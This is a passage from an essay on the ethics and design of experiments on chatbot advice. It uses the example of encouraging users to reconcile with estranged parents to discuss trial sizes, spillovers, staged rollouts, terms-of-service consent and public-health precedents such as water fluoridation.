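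This objection has some force, especially when the model's answers are worded as if they were certainly right. It is weaker when the answers are presented as one view among several, or when the model's output tells users that the company is comparing two approaches. The objection also applies to many ordinary practices that involve no experiment. OpenAI already gives different models to free and paying users, and a single model can give different answers to the same question because its words are selected partly by chance. Meyer and colleagues tested a similar case, a walk-in clinic where patients see whichever doctor is free and different doctors prescribe different drugs. Treatment there is unequal and effectively random with or without a trial. Aversion to the trial was about 30 per cent smaller in that case, but it didn't disappear.

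A deliberate difference between users still needs more justification than an accidental one. A company can justify it on the grounds that it is temporary and that everyone will get the better version at the end. The company loses that justification if, once the results are clear, it keeps a group on the worse version because the comparison is still commercially useful.

Two sisters with the same father could also get opposite advice about him. If both ask, the chance of this is 50 per cent when half of all users get the new version, and about 2 per cent when 1 per cent of users do. A small trial therefore creates fewer such conflicts, but it leaves the few people in it more alone.

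Universal release avoids that isolation, an advantage that Meyer's simple argument leaves out. If everyone gets the same advice, journalists and counsellors can notice it, compare cases and complain, and the company's own staff and their families get it too. In a trial on 1 per cent of users who don't know they are in it, each person sees only a slightly pushy chatbot. A company that runs a small trial should therefore publish the wording of both versions and the dates of the trial, even if it doesn't say who is in which group.

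Some kinds of help should never vary between groups in a trial. If a user says she is in danger, she needs to hear how to get to safety, and withholding this from a random half of such users would be wrong no matter how much anyone learned from it.

### Learning without changing any answers

Observation is an alternative to both testing and universal release. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied the same question as Facebook without hiding anything from users. They observed a random sample of Twitter users, and what those users had been exposed to, during one week in September 2014, and used a statistical model to discount some of the other explanations for a link between what people read and what they wrote.

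Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, used rainfall in place of random assignment in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and it also affected posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Since the rain couldn't have affected those friends directly, the researchers could treat the effect on their posts as contagion.

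A chatbot company could try something similar. Its current model may already answer questions about parents more warmly or coolly by chance, so the company could ask users who received each kind of answer how things went. This would expose nobody to a new risk, although it raises questions of privacy. Users' wording also influences the answers, so the company would have to generate several answers to each question to see which differences were due to chance. It would learn little about advice that the current model never gives, and the chance differences may be too small to have measurable effects. But the users' reports could be enough to show that encouragement is dangerous, which would make a trial unnecessary.

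### When to compare, and when to do neither

Universal release is worse than a comparison when all of the following are true:

- either version would be acceptable as the default for every group that might get it
- informed people are uncertain which version has better effects
- a trial can measure those effects, and the company will act on them
- waiting a few weeks would do no serious harm

Encouragement after an ordinary quarrel could meet these conditions. If it does, releasing it to everyone would expose a hundred times as many people as a 1 per cent trial, and the company would learn less. In a talk, Meyer (2019) said that organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Chatbot users are less captive than patients, but they can't easily run the comparison themselves, so the company seems to have much the same duty.

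A comparison is wrong when informed people already know that the present version is doing harm, as with the advice to stop taking insulin, because the company would knowingly leave the control group in danger. The company can study the effects of the correction in other ways.

A new version that would be wrong to give to anyone should be neither tested nor released. In the Esade interview, Simonsohn advises leaving objectionable policies out of experiments, and surveying users when in doubt about what they would accept. Suppose an update encourages reconciliation because users with family troubles talk to the chatbot more. Testing it on 1 per cent of askers would wrong fewer people than a full release, but still 12,000 a week. A survey would help only if it described the purpose honestly and included people who have left violent homes, whose objections would barely affect an average of all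 users.

The choice is harder when some informed people think the new version is wrong in principle and others think it is good. A devout user and a secular one, for example, might disagree about a model that treats honouring one's parents as a duty. A trial can't settle that disagreement, and releasing the model to everyone would impose one side's answer on the other. The company could keep the neutral list as the default and let users ask for advice from a particular moral or religious point of view.

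## Designing the comparison: numbers, spillovers and stages

A company that compares the two answers about parents has to work out how many people should get the new one. The four-week trial on 1 per cent of askers would give it to 48,000 people, which may be too few if the harm the company fears is rare.

### How many people a trial needs

The calculation starts with two conventions, which *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) explains for surgeons. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one, usually 5 per cent. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80 or 90 per cent. The company, not a statistician, must also choose the smallest difference worth detecting, because that choice depends on how much harm matters.

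For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula which, for individually randomised people, comes to:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who suffer the outcome with the old version, and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the new one. From standard tables, a is 1.96 for 5 per cent significance and b is 0.84 for 80 per cent power.

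Suppose that serious harm, such as an assault by a relative, follows 1.0 in 1,000 of these conversations before the update and 1.5 in 1,000 after it. Both rates are invented. The calculation is then:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0015 × 0.9985 = about 0.0025
- (0.0015 − 0.001)² = 0.00000025
- 7.84 × 0.0025 ÷ 0.00000025 = about 78,000 people in each group

One per cent of users includes 12,000 askers a week, so the group given the update reaches its full size in about six and a half weeks. At 0.5 extra harms per 1,000 askers, about 39 more people in that group would be harmed. Releasing the update to everyone would cause about 600 extra harms every week. The four-week trial, with 48,000 people in each group, would miss the increase about four times in ten.

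A comparison with 80 per cent power still has a one-in-five chance of missing a real increase in assaults. Raising the power to 90 per cent takes about 105,000 people in each group and causes about 52 extra harms. The company could instead enlarge only the comparison group, whose members face no new risk because they get the answer they would have got anyway. With five times as many people on the old version as on the new one, it could keep 80 per cent power with about 53,000 people on the new version and about 27 extra harms. It would have to follow up more than 260,000 people on the old version.

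Many of those people won't reply. Hickey and colleagues allow for this by dividing the sample by the share expected to stay in the study. If half of users answer a question about their family some weeks later, each group needs 156,000 people, and the extra harms double to 78. This adjustment assumes people who reply resemble those who don't. A woman whose father has taken her phone won't reply, and if the new group has more such women than the other, the company will underestimate the harm however many people it adds.

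### When a trial is too small to be safe

In the table, the increase stays at 50 per cent while the harm becomes rarer. All the rates are invented, and the trial again includes 1 per cent of askers.

| Harm before and after | People in each group | Time to fill the new group | Extra harms in the trial | Extra harms after universal release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.5 per 1,000 | 78,000 | 6.5 weeks | 39 | 600 a week |
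| 1.0 and 1.5 per 10,000 | 785,000 | 65 weeks | 39 | 60 a week |
| 1.0 and 1.5 per 100,000 | 7.8 million | over 12 years | 39 | 6 a week |

The number of extra harms in the trial stays the same because the company has to see roughly that many before it can rule out chance. Only the time it takes to see them changes. If the harm in the last row is death, a trial with 78,000 people in each group would average about one death per group. The company would see nothing unusual, release the update, and cause about 300 deaths a year.

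Smaller increases are also hard to detect. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. They consider it unethical to enroll too few people as well as too many, because the subjects of a trial that is too small take a risk and possibly nobody learns anything.

A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that an update is safe. Suppose the trial of 78,000 finds 78 serious harms in each group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the result, extends to an increase of 0.31 per 1,000. At universal release, that increase would mean about 380 extra harms a week.

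The refuge worker imagined earlier wanted fewer than 1 in 5,000 people hurt, or 0.2 per 1,000. If she means extra people hurt, a tie among 78,000 people isn't enough to show that the change meets her limit, and the company would need a tie among about 192,000. The therapist, who would tolerate ten times as much harm, could accept the smaller trial, so the two may disagree about whether it is large enough even when they agree about its results.

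The company can combine several related harms, such as assaults, threats and having to leave home in fear, into one outcome. Hickey and colleagues mention such composite outcomes as a way to get more events from the same number of people. But if threats are far more common than assaults, a fall in threats could hide a rise in assaults. For the rarest harms, reading individual cases is more useful than comparing rates. If a user dies after visiting a parent whom the model encouraged her to see, the company should read that conversation at once rather than wait for more deaths.

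### Spillovers to families and friends

A *spillover* is an effect of one person's treatment on someone in another group, or on someone who never used the product. For example, if the son turns up at the estranged father's door and frightens him, a trial that follows only the people who asked the model will miss the harm. The company could ask the son how his father is, but his account wouldn't be neutral, because he has just decided to make peace.

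Users also influence each other. A woman whose model encouraged her to call her father may pass the advice on to a friend whose model only listed options. Suppose the company gave the encouragement to half of the people who asked, and a fifth of the other half picked up the same idea from friends. The rate of harm in the comparison group would rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000, so the measured increase would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. The company would underestimate the harm by a fifth and need about 127,000 people in each group to detect it.

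In a 1 per cent trial this kind of contamination hardly matters, because few people in the comparison group know anyone who got the new answer. Those who got it still influence others, but mostly people the company isn't following.

### Randomising towns instead of people

The usual remedy for contamination is to randomise by group. Everyone in one town gets the encouragement and everyone in another gets the list, so that friends mostly have the same version. Rutterford and colleagues note that people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, which means that each additional person provides less new information. The company must therefore multiply its sample by the *design effect*:

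1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of people in each group, and rho is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. If the groups are towns, a rho of 0 means that knowing someone's town doesn't help predict their outcome, and a rho of 1 means that everyone in a town has the same outcome. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of rho are between 0 and 0.20.

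With 50 askers per town and a rho of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. That roughly doubles the required sample, to about 155,000 people in each half of the trial. With 500 askers per town, the design effect is almost 11, so a trial using many small towns needs far fewer people than one using a few large towns. The disadvantage is that people in small towns have more friends outside their town.

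Rutterford and colleagues advise against using rho when the outcome is very rare, and this example shows why. For a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, a rho of 0.02 implies that the typical town differs from the average by about 4.5 per 1,000, which is hard to believe. If the typical difference were only 0.25 per 1,000, towns of 50 askers would need hardly any extra people. Doubling the number of people is more realistic for a common outcome, such as whether users are in touch with their parents.

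Towns are also an awkward unit to randomise, because estranged parents often live in a different town from their children. Randomising whole families would be better in theory, but the company would have to know who is related to whom, including people who have cut contact so that they can't be found.

### Rolling out region by region

A company can also randomise the date on which each region gets the update. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that every group starts with the old treatment, and groups switch to the new one at regular intervals, in a random order, until all of them have it. Swedish researchers planned a national stepped-wedge trial of new criteria for diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy. Their protocol, *Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden*,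 recommends the design for changes that are likely to do more good than harm.

The main weakness is that the old version gets most of its data early and the new version gets most of its data late. Anything else that changes in the meantime can look like an effect of the update. Suppose that four regions switch one at a time over five months as Christmas approaches, and that the update has no effect whatever. Harm rises everywhere because more people visit their families:

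| Month | Harm per 1,000 in every region | Regions with the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4 |

Averaged over all regions and months, serious harm is 1.1 per 1,000 without the update and 1.3 with it, so a harmless update seems to have raised serious harm by almost a fifth. The company can avoid this error by comparing regions only within the same month. *The batched stepped wedge design* calls it essential to account for time in both the sample-size calculation and the analysis. Comparing only within months leaves month 5 with no comparison, although that is when the most people have the update.

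The order of the regions should be random too. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, argue that this removes the possibility of systematic bias in who goes first. A company that chose the order itself might start where it expects the best results. The company should also avoid other changes to the model during the rollout, or make them everywhere on the same day.

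A stepped rollout is a poor first trial because the plan is to give everyone the update eventually. It is better suited to an update that has already passed a smaller test.

### Shared norms

All of these designs would miss some effects. Suppose that over five years a chatbot's encouragement makes people less tolerant of anyone who cuts off a parent. Friends stop offering a spare room, and a parent who once would have apologised now waits for the child to come back. Users whose model still gives the neutral list live among the same friends and relatives, so the change affects them too. If approval of estrangement falls from 50 to 40 per cent in both groups, the company will find no difference between them and conclude that the update had no effect.

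Randomising towns helps only a little, since towns share newspapers, films and laws. Comparing whole countries would reveal more, but there are fewer than 200. The company could ask the same survey questions every year, starting before the release, in countries with and without the update. The results would be weak evidence, because attitudes to family change for many other reasons.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

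Researchers can run such trials with people who know they are taking part. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with participants who had given explicit informed consent (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their questions in advance, after a pilot with about 100 people.

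The researchers recruited 2,539 people, offered them $100 each for completing the study, and gave them special ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned the subject of the conversations, which was personal, practical or up to the participant, for a total of nine conditions. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to stop.

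In the end, 981 people completed the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although the conversations differed between conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they got. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

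Phang and colleagues' summary of the same trial had been more positive about the voice versions, linking them to less loneliness and dependence after adjusting for how long people used them. Such adjustments can mislead because participants decided how long to talk after the researchers assigned them a version, and the version may have influenced that decision, so comparing people with equal usage is no longer fair.

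With about 327 people per version, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trial gives some evidence against large effects on loneliness over four weeks, but little evidence about small ones. All the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. At the rate of serious harm assumed for the reconciliation update, there would be about one case among 981 people. A similar experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), had 183 participants.

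A company could still get consent from a large sample by asking for it in the chat when someone raises the question about a parent. If one in ten agreed, 120,000 people would join each week, enough to fill both groups of 78,000 in about nine days. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the comparison between the two groups of volunteers would still be fair. Phang and colleagues write that users should be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it. The lead authors work at OpenAI, and by their standard a secret test of advice about parents would be unacceptable.

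### Stages and stopping thresholds

The company should publish its plan before the first user gets the new answer. The plan should name one main measure, here the rate of serious harm six weeks after the conversation, and any others, such as whether users regret what they did. A company that checks 20 unrelated measures at 5 per cent significance can expect one false result, and may be tempted to announce it. The plan should also name the groups of users the analysts will examine separately. Heavy users should be one of these groups, since Phang and colleagues found that a small number of them accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

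A sound rollout could then go through five stages. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | Who gets the new answer | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 volunteers | One confirmed case of encouragement to visit a parent described as violent, or too few replies to the follow-up questions |
| Small trial | 1 per cent of askers, until there are 78,000 | 20 more serious harms than in the comparison group at the halfway point, or a significant increase at the end |
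| Town trial | Askers in a random 10 per cent of towns | A confidence interval that still includes an increase of 0.2 per 1,000 at the end |
| Regional rollout | Six regions in random order, one every six weeks | More harm in regions with the update than in those still waiting |
| General release | Everyone except a random 1 per cent, for a year | Worse results than in that 1 per cent |

A death or life-threatening injury that may be connected to an answer should pause any stage until someone has investigated it.

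The threshold of 20 in the small trial is based on the invented rates. Halfway through, with 39,000 people in each group, the company expects about 39 serious harms in the comparison group. If the two versions are equally safe, the new group has only about a 1 per cent chance of having at least 20 more serious harms than the comparison group. If the update raises harm by half, the company has about an even chance of seeing that difference and stopping early.

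The company could check the results more often, but repeated checks produce more false alarms. Testing at 5 per cent significance after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually correct for this by making each test stricter. I think the company should tolerate more false alarms when testing for harm than when claiming a benefit, because a false alarm delays a good update by a few months, while a missed harm may put people in danger.

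Early stopping also works only if the reports arrive early enough. If they take six weeks, the company will have filled almost the whole new group before it hears about the first week's askers. It should therefore pause at 39,000 and wait for the reports before continuing.

Even after a perfect tie in the small trial, the town trial carries a risk. Ten per cent of towns would include about 780,000 askers over six and a half weeks. The tie doesn't rule out an increase in serious harm of 0.31 per 1,000 askers, which would mean about 240 more people seriously harmed. The company should go ahead only if the small trial has also found a benefit large enough to justify that risk.

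With six weeks of follow-up at each step, the first four stages take almost a year and a half. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model it used in the pilot. It could carry the two versions of the advice over to each new model and introduce that model to both groups on the same day. This would keep the comparison fair, but an answer that was safe from the old model might not be safe from the new one, so the company would have to repeat at least the pilot.

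## Whether accepting the terms of service is consent

Most people who get a new version of a chatbot have agreed only to the company's terms of service, usually by clicking a button when they signed up. Facebook's researchers claimed that such a click was informed consent. University and hospital researchers normally need far more than a click before they experiment on a person.

### What researchers must tell people

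In the United States, these researchers follow the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. It doesn't bind most companies, but it is specific enough to be a useful standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), people must learn several things before they take part:

- that this is research, what it is for and how long it will last
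- what will happen to them, and which parts are experimental
- the foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternatives
- how the researchers will protect their data, whom to contact, and, in riskier studies, whether they will get treatment or compensation if they are hurt
- that they can refuse or leave at any time, without a penalty and without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to

According to Clark University's *Guide to Informed Consent Changes*, the latest revision of the rule newly requires researchers to give the information a reasonable person would want and to put the key points first. They also can't use a consent form to make people give up legal rights or excuse the researchers from liability for negligence.

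The key points about a trial of the reconciliation update would fit on a phone screen. For four weeks, the company is comparing two kinds of advice about estranged parents. One encourages contact and the other lists options, and each user will get one at random. Some people who renew contact get hurt. Users can switch to the list of options at any time, and the rest of the chatbot will work as before.

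The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Informed Consent FAQs* lists three cases in which researchers don't need consent: the research is of an exempt kind, an ethics board waives consent, or the head of the department waives it. A board may grant a waiver only if the study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of everyday life, and researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must tell them about the study afterwards. If the study uses data that identify people, the researchers must also show that they couldn't practicably do it without the identifying information.

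The reconciliation trial would probably fail the first two conditions. At the invented rates used earlier, the encouragement causes one extra serious harm for every 2,000 people who ask, which is more than an everyday risk. Getting consent is also practicable, since OpenAI and MIT recruited more than 2,500 consenting people for their trial of ChatGPT. A test of shorter greetings would be much more likely to get a waiver.

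The rule has a separate consent waiver for studies that test changes to public benefits and services, which is the closest it comes to addressing an update to a mass product. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an earlier edition, required state or local officials to run or approve such a study, and no such officials run or approve a chatbot company's updates.

### What users agree to instead

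OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms differ from these rules on almost every point. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers people outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, records the same text on 21 October 2026 on its page *OpenAI Terms of Use*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. The table's entries on research use also draw on OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May 2026, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarises changes up to 8 July 2026.

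| | Common Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before anyone takes part | 30 days for changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact you" | The company may modify its services "at any time without notice to you" |
| Research use | A stated purpose and duration | The company may use personal data to improve its services and "conduct research" | The company may use conversations to improve its services; people choose whether to join studies, surveys and interviews |
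| Opting out | Of the whole study, at any time | Of training on the user's conversations | The same, except for conversations that the user rates or the company flags for safety review |
| Refusing a change | No penalty | The user must stop using the services | A user who rejects new terms must stop using the services |
| Liability | No release from liability for negligence | At most $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, where the law allows | At most $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, where the law allows |

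OpenAI promises users notice of changes to its terms, but not of changes to the model. The company could change all of ChatGPT's advice about families without altering a word of the terms, so it would owe these users no warning. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* is worded slightly differently. It provides for 30 days' notice of "changes that materially adversely impact you", in a clause about both the terms and the services, so a user in Dublin could argue that it covers a harmful value change. This would rarely help her, because a company that thinks its update is an improvement won't announce it as adverse.

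The opt-out also covers only training. A woman who turns off training keeps most of her conversations from being used to train future models, but she still gets the new answer about her father, and the setting doesn't remove her from A/B tests.

Companies can give notice when they want to. Anthropic published a new privacy policy a month before it took effect, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that in October 2026 the company announced it would ban sustained and needless cruelty towards its models from November. Users therefore had some weeks to consider the new rule on how they treat Claude, but Anthropic's terms don't guarantee them any warning before a change in how Claude advises them.

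Chiong (2014), in *Informed consent in social media research*, says that clicking "Agree" on blanket terms clearly fails the Common Rule's requirements for informed consent. Schroeder (2016), in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, agrees, though she notes that people still debate whether terms of use are consent in some other sense. She says American companies need only make a notice available and needn't offer a way to opt out.

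### Whether people read the terms

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the terms they accept in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020). They asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. One clause in its terms of service had users hand over their first-born child as payment, and another was about sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency.

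The terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. The privacy policy would have taken about half an hour, but 74 per cent skipped it by choosing a quick way to join, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The clauses about the child and the data were missed by 98 per cent of students.

The participants were students joining a free social network, so the exact figures may not hold for people signing up to a chatbot. They are probably not very different, though, since both groups want to start using a service and neither can negotiate its terms. Not reading the terms is arguably sensible when reading them takes three quarters of an hour and the only alternative to accepting is to go without the service.

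A contract is usually valid even if the person who signed it didn't read it. Someone who signs a mortgage unread has still agreed to it, partly because she could have read it or paid a lawyer to. But a lawyer who read a chatbot's terms of service could tell a user only that the service may change, not that it might one day encourage her to call her father, because the terms don't mention that.

### The case that acceptance is enough

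Those who think accepting the terms is consent can point out that people often agree to arrangements whose details will change. A newspaper's subscribers don't approve each new columnist, and a patient doesn't sign a form whenever her family doctor changes his mind about diet. They authorise someone to use judgement and can go elsewhere if they dislike the results. A person who opens a ChatGPT account knows, or should know, that OpenAI will keep working on the product. The model also only gives advice, and the user decides what to do with it.

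Asking for consent to every change would be worse than useless. If a company made 100 changes a year and a user needed two minutes to understand each, she would spend more than three hours a year on consent forms, nearly all for changes to answers she will never see. For 1.2 billion users, that is 4 billion hours a year. Most people would soon click "yes" without reading, and they would miss the one form that mattered. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that students who felt overloaded by information were less likely to read terms.

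Some ethicists have similar doubts about consent in medicine. Chiong describes a growing view that strict consent requirements are burdensome and can prevent important research, particularly studies of large collections of medical records. In *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), the bioethicist Eric Meslin says one could argue that Facebook's users implied consent by clicking "agree".

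This argument holds for routine maintenance. A company doesn't need permission to fix garbled lists and would fix fewer if it had to ask, so requiring consent to every edit is the wrong remedy. But for the argument to justify the reconciliation update, accepting the terms must also count as consent to a change that could affect whether someone goes back to a violent home.

### What the click can't cover

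Suppose the woman who asks about her father opened her account two years ago to practise Spanish. The company hadn't thought of the update then, so it couldn't have told her its purpose or risks. The newspaper comparison is weaker than it looks here, because subscribers buy a paper partly for its opinions and see the same columns as everyone else, whereas she signed up for help with Spanish and only later used the model for advice about her family.

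The Common Rule does allow people to agree in advance to research that nobody has planned yet. This *broad consent* covers only storing identifiable information and biological samples and using them in later research. Researchers can't use it to try a new treatment on someone. The limit makes sense, because later research on a blood sample may reveal something private about the donor, but it won't influence what she does.

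The right to leave is useful only to people who know that something has changed. When OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic, users noticed within days because the flattery appeared in all sorts of conversations. The encouragement to reconcile appears only when someone asks about a parent, and a woman who asks for the first time has no earlier answer to compare it with. Until she hears about the update, the company can't infer what she thinks of it from her continued use of the chatbot, and she may call her father before then.

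Users may also misunderstand what the product normally does. In *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the psychologist Miguel Roig says he had assumed that Facebook would show him whatever his friends posted. He argues that the important question about consent is what the people affected would expect. Someone who expects a plain list of options may take the model's encouragement as a judgement about her own case, when everyone who asks now gets it.

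Someone who uses a chatbot twice a month can leave easily, but leaving is much harder for a woman who relies on it every day for her job or has no one else to talk to at night. OpenAI lets users export their chat history, but another company's model won't necessarily make good use of it. To refuse one kind of advice about her father, she must give up help with everything else. The Common Rule forbids this sort of penalty, although a lawyer might reply that nobody is entitled to a chatbot. Switching may not help for long, since the next company can change its model too.

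People whom a user asks about, such as her father, haven't agreed to the terms. OpenAI forbids users from using the model's answers about a person for purposes that could have a "legal or material impact" on that person, such as decisions about jobs, credit or housing. This may protect a tenant from a landlord who asks ChatGPT whom to evict. But the rule makes the user responsible and doesn't limit how the company changes the model's advice.

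Ordinary advisers also affect third parties without asking them. A friend who says "call your dad" doesn't need the dad's permission, and advice would be impossible if she did. So the company may still be allowed to give the advice without the father's consent, but it needs a collective justification for exposing him to a risk and can't cite his daughter's acceptance of the terms.

Shorter, plainer terms wouldn't solve these problems. The woman could understand every sentence and still not know about the update, and her father still wouldn't have agreed to them.

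### Five alternatives to the click

The alternatives give the woman different kinds of protection:

| | Does she know before she acts on the advice? | Can she refuse and keep the rest of the product? | Does it work for a general release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Yes, if the notice comes with the answer | Only if it includes a choice | Yes |
| Opt-in testing | Yes | Yes | No, it covers only the trial |
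| Choice of version | Yes, if the company explains the difference | Yes | Yes, while the company maintains both |
| Consent to a class of changes | In outline | Yes, if the company makes it optional | Yes, within the class |
| Debriefing afterwards | Usually not | No | No |

*Notice* is easy to give, but its value depends on where it appears. Few people read release notes, and a banner for all users would interrupt a thousand people for each one who asks about a parent that week. A line above the answer would reach only those who ask. It could explain that the model now encourages people to repair family relationships, and offer the list of options instead. This would avoid most of the 4 billion hours, because users would read only about changes that affect their answer.

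*Opt-in testing* comes closest to informed consent. Meslin raises the usual scientific objection, that asking for consent may change how people behave. A woman who knows that the encouragement is part of a test may take it less seriously, and the trial would then underestimate the harm. Suppose this reduces the effect by a fifth, so that serious harm in the new group is 1.4 per 1,000 instead of 1.5. By the formula used earlier, each group would need about 117,000 people instead of 78,000. If one asker in ten agreed to take part, filling both groups would take two weeks instead of nine days. Asking permission is well worth five extra days, although the larger trial would still underestimate the harm to people who later get the advice without knowing about a test.

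Consent to a trial lasts only until the trial ends. If the results are good and the company releases the update to everyone, users who weren't in the trial haven't agreed to the update, so the company needs some other arrangement for them.

A *choice of version* lets people refuse the new advice without losing the product. ChatGPT users can already approximate this by building a custom version, called a GPT, and instructing it only to list options. But under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which are part of the user's agreement, the company may remove any GPT at any time without notice. A setting that the company promised to keep for a year would be safer. But most people never change their settings, so the company should offer the choice when the question comes up.

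*Consent to a class of changes* would let a company ask once for permission to make or test many similar edits. The class must be narrow enough for a person to imagine the worst thing that could happen. "Improvements to our services" is too broad, since every company thinks its changes are improvements. A better request would be to test different advice about family relationships for up to four weeks at a time, excluding people who have mentioned violence. The permission should lapse after a year, because people forget what they agreed to.

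Anthropic has already asked its users for separate consent to the use of their data. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* said the company would not train its models on people's chats unless they opted in, reported a chat, or had one flagged for safety review. In 2025 Anthropic asked users to choose whether to allow training. According to its *Updates to our consumer terms*, the limit for keeping data rose to five years for people who agreed and stayed at 30 days for those who didn't. People could refuse and keep using Claude. However, the present terms allow training unless a user opts out. The same default would be a mistake for advice about violent parents, since a user who doesn't answer may only have missed the question.

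*Debriefing* means telling people after a study what the researchers did and why. Psychologists use it when telling people beforehand would ruin the study. Elizabeth Buchanan, an ethicist also quoted in *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, says deception can be acceptable under certain conditions, including a debriefing and support such as counselling. Six weeks after the conversation, the company could tell the woman that her answer was part of a test, show her the list she didn't get, and ask whether she is safe. If she has only exchanged a few letters with her father, she can still reconsider.

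If he has already hurt her, the debriefing comes too late. It could put her in danger if she has moved back in and he reads her phone, so the first message shouldn't mention him or the subject of her question. Meslin also wonders whether it was worse for Facebook's users to learn about the experiment afterwards. Some people would surely rather not know, but a company that doesn't tell them for that reason is also protecting itself.

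The company should test the reconciliation update only on people who opt in. If it then releases the new answer, it should put a notice and a choice above that answer. Debriefing alone is enough only for tests that an ethics board would allow without consent, such as the greetings test.

None of this gives the father a say. The company can reduce the risk to him through the model's advice. For example, the model could suggest sending a letter before visiting, since he can choose not to answer a letter.

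## Acting without individual consent: what public health allows

The father in the example can't consent to his daughter's chatbot encouraging her to call him. Public health officials also act on people who haven't consented, and ethicists have worked out when they may do so. A standard example is water fluoridation, in which a town adds fluoride to its drinking water to protect residents' teeth. Every house gets the same water, so the town can't give fluoride only to residents who want it. If it needed everyone's consent, one household could block fluoridation for all the others.

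The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* describes public health as a communal good, meaning that one person's benefits can't readily be separated from another's. Fluoridation fits this description only partly, because each child's healthier teeth are a separate benefit, even though the town can't fluoridate the water for some households and not others.

### Fluoridation from 1945 to 2026

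In the 1930s and early 1940s, American researchers found less tooth decay in places where the water naturally contained about 1 milligram of fluoride per litre. On 25 January 1945, the city of Grand Rapids, Michigan, began fluoridating its water to test whether added fluoride would have the same effect, with nearby Muskegon as the control. The CDC's *Timeline for Community Water Fluoridation* lists the two as one of four pairs of cities in a trial planned to last 15 years.

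Muskegon received fluoride before the trial ended. Lennon's *One in a million*, a commentary on the trial, dates the switch to July 1951, when Muskegon's officials had seen the early results and decided to fluoridate too. (Lennon later says this was after five years, but by his own dates it was almost six and a half.) American City & County's *Fluoride* also puts the switch six years into the trial.

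The decision was reasonable for Muskegon's children, but it cost the trial its control city. Dentists examined children there for three more years, but the 15-year results compare Grand Rapids only with its own past. Decay had fallen by 50 to 63 per cent among children aged 12 to 14, and without a control nobody could say how much of that would have happened anyway. The US Public Health Service had already endorsed fluoridation in 1950, and by 1960 fluoridated water reached about 50 million Americans.

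The benefit now looks much smaller. Cochrane's latest systematic review, *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?* (2024), separates studies from before and after 1975, when fluoride toothpaste became widespread. In the later studies, starting fluoridation prevented decay in an estimated 0.24 baby teeth per child, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.52) that just includes no benefit. The reviewers had low confidence in this estimate, which comes from two non-randomised studies of 2,908 children. They were unsure whether fluoridation helps permanent teeth or narrows the gap between rich and poor. At 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level American authorities recommend, about 12 per cent of people have marks on their teeth that may bother them.

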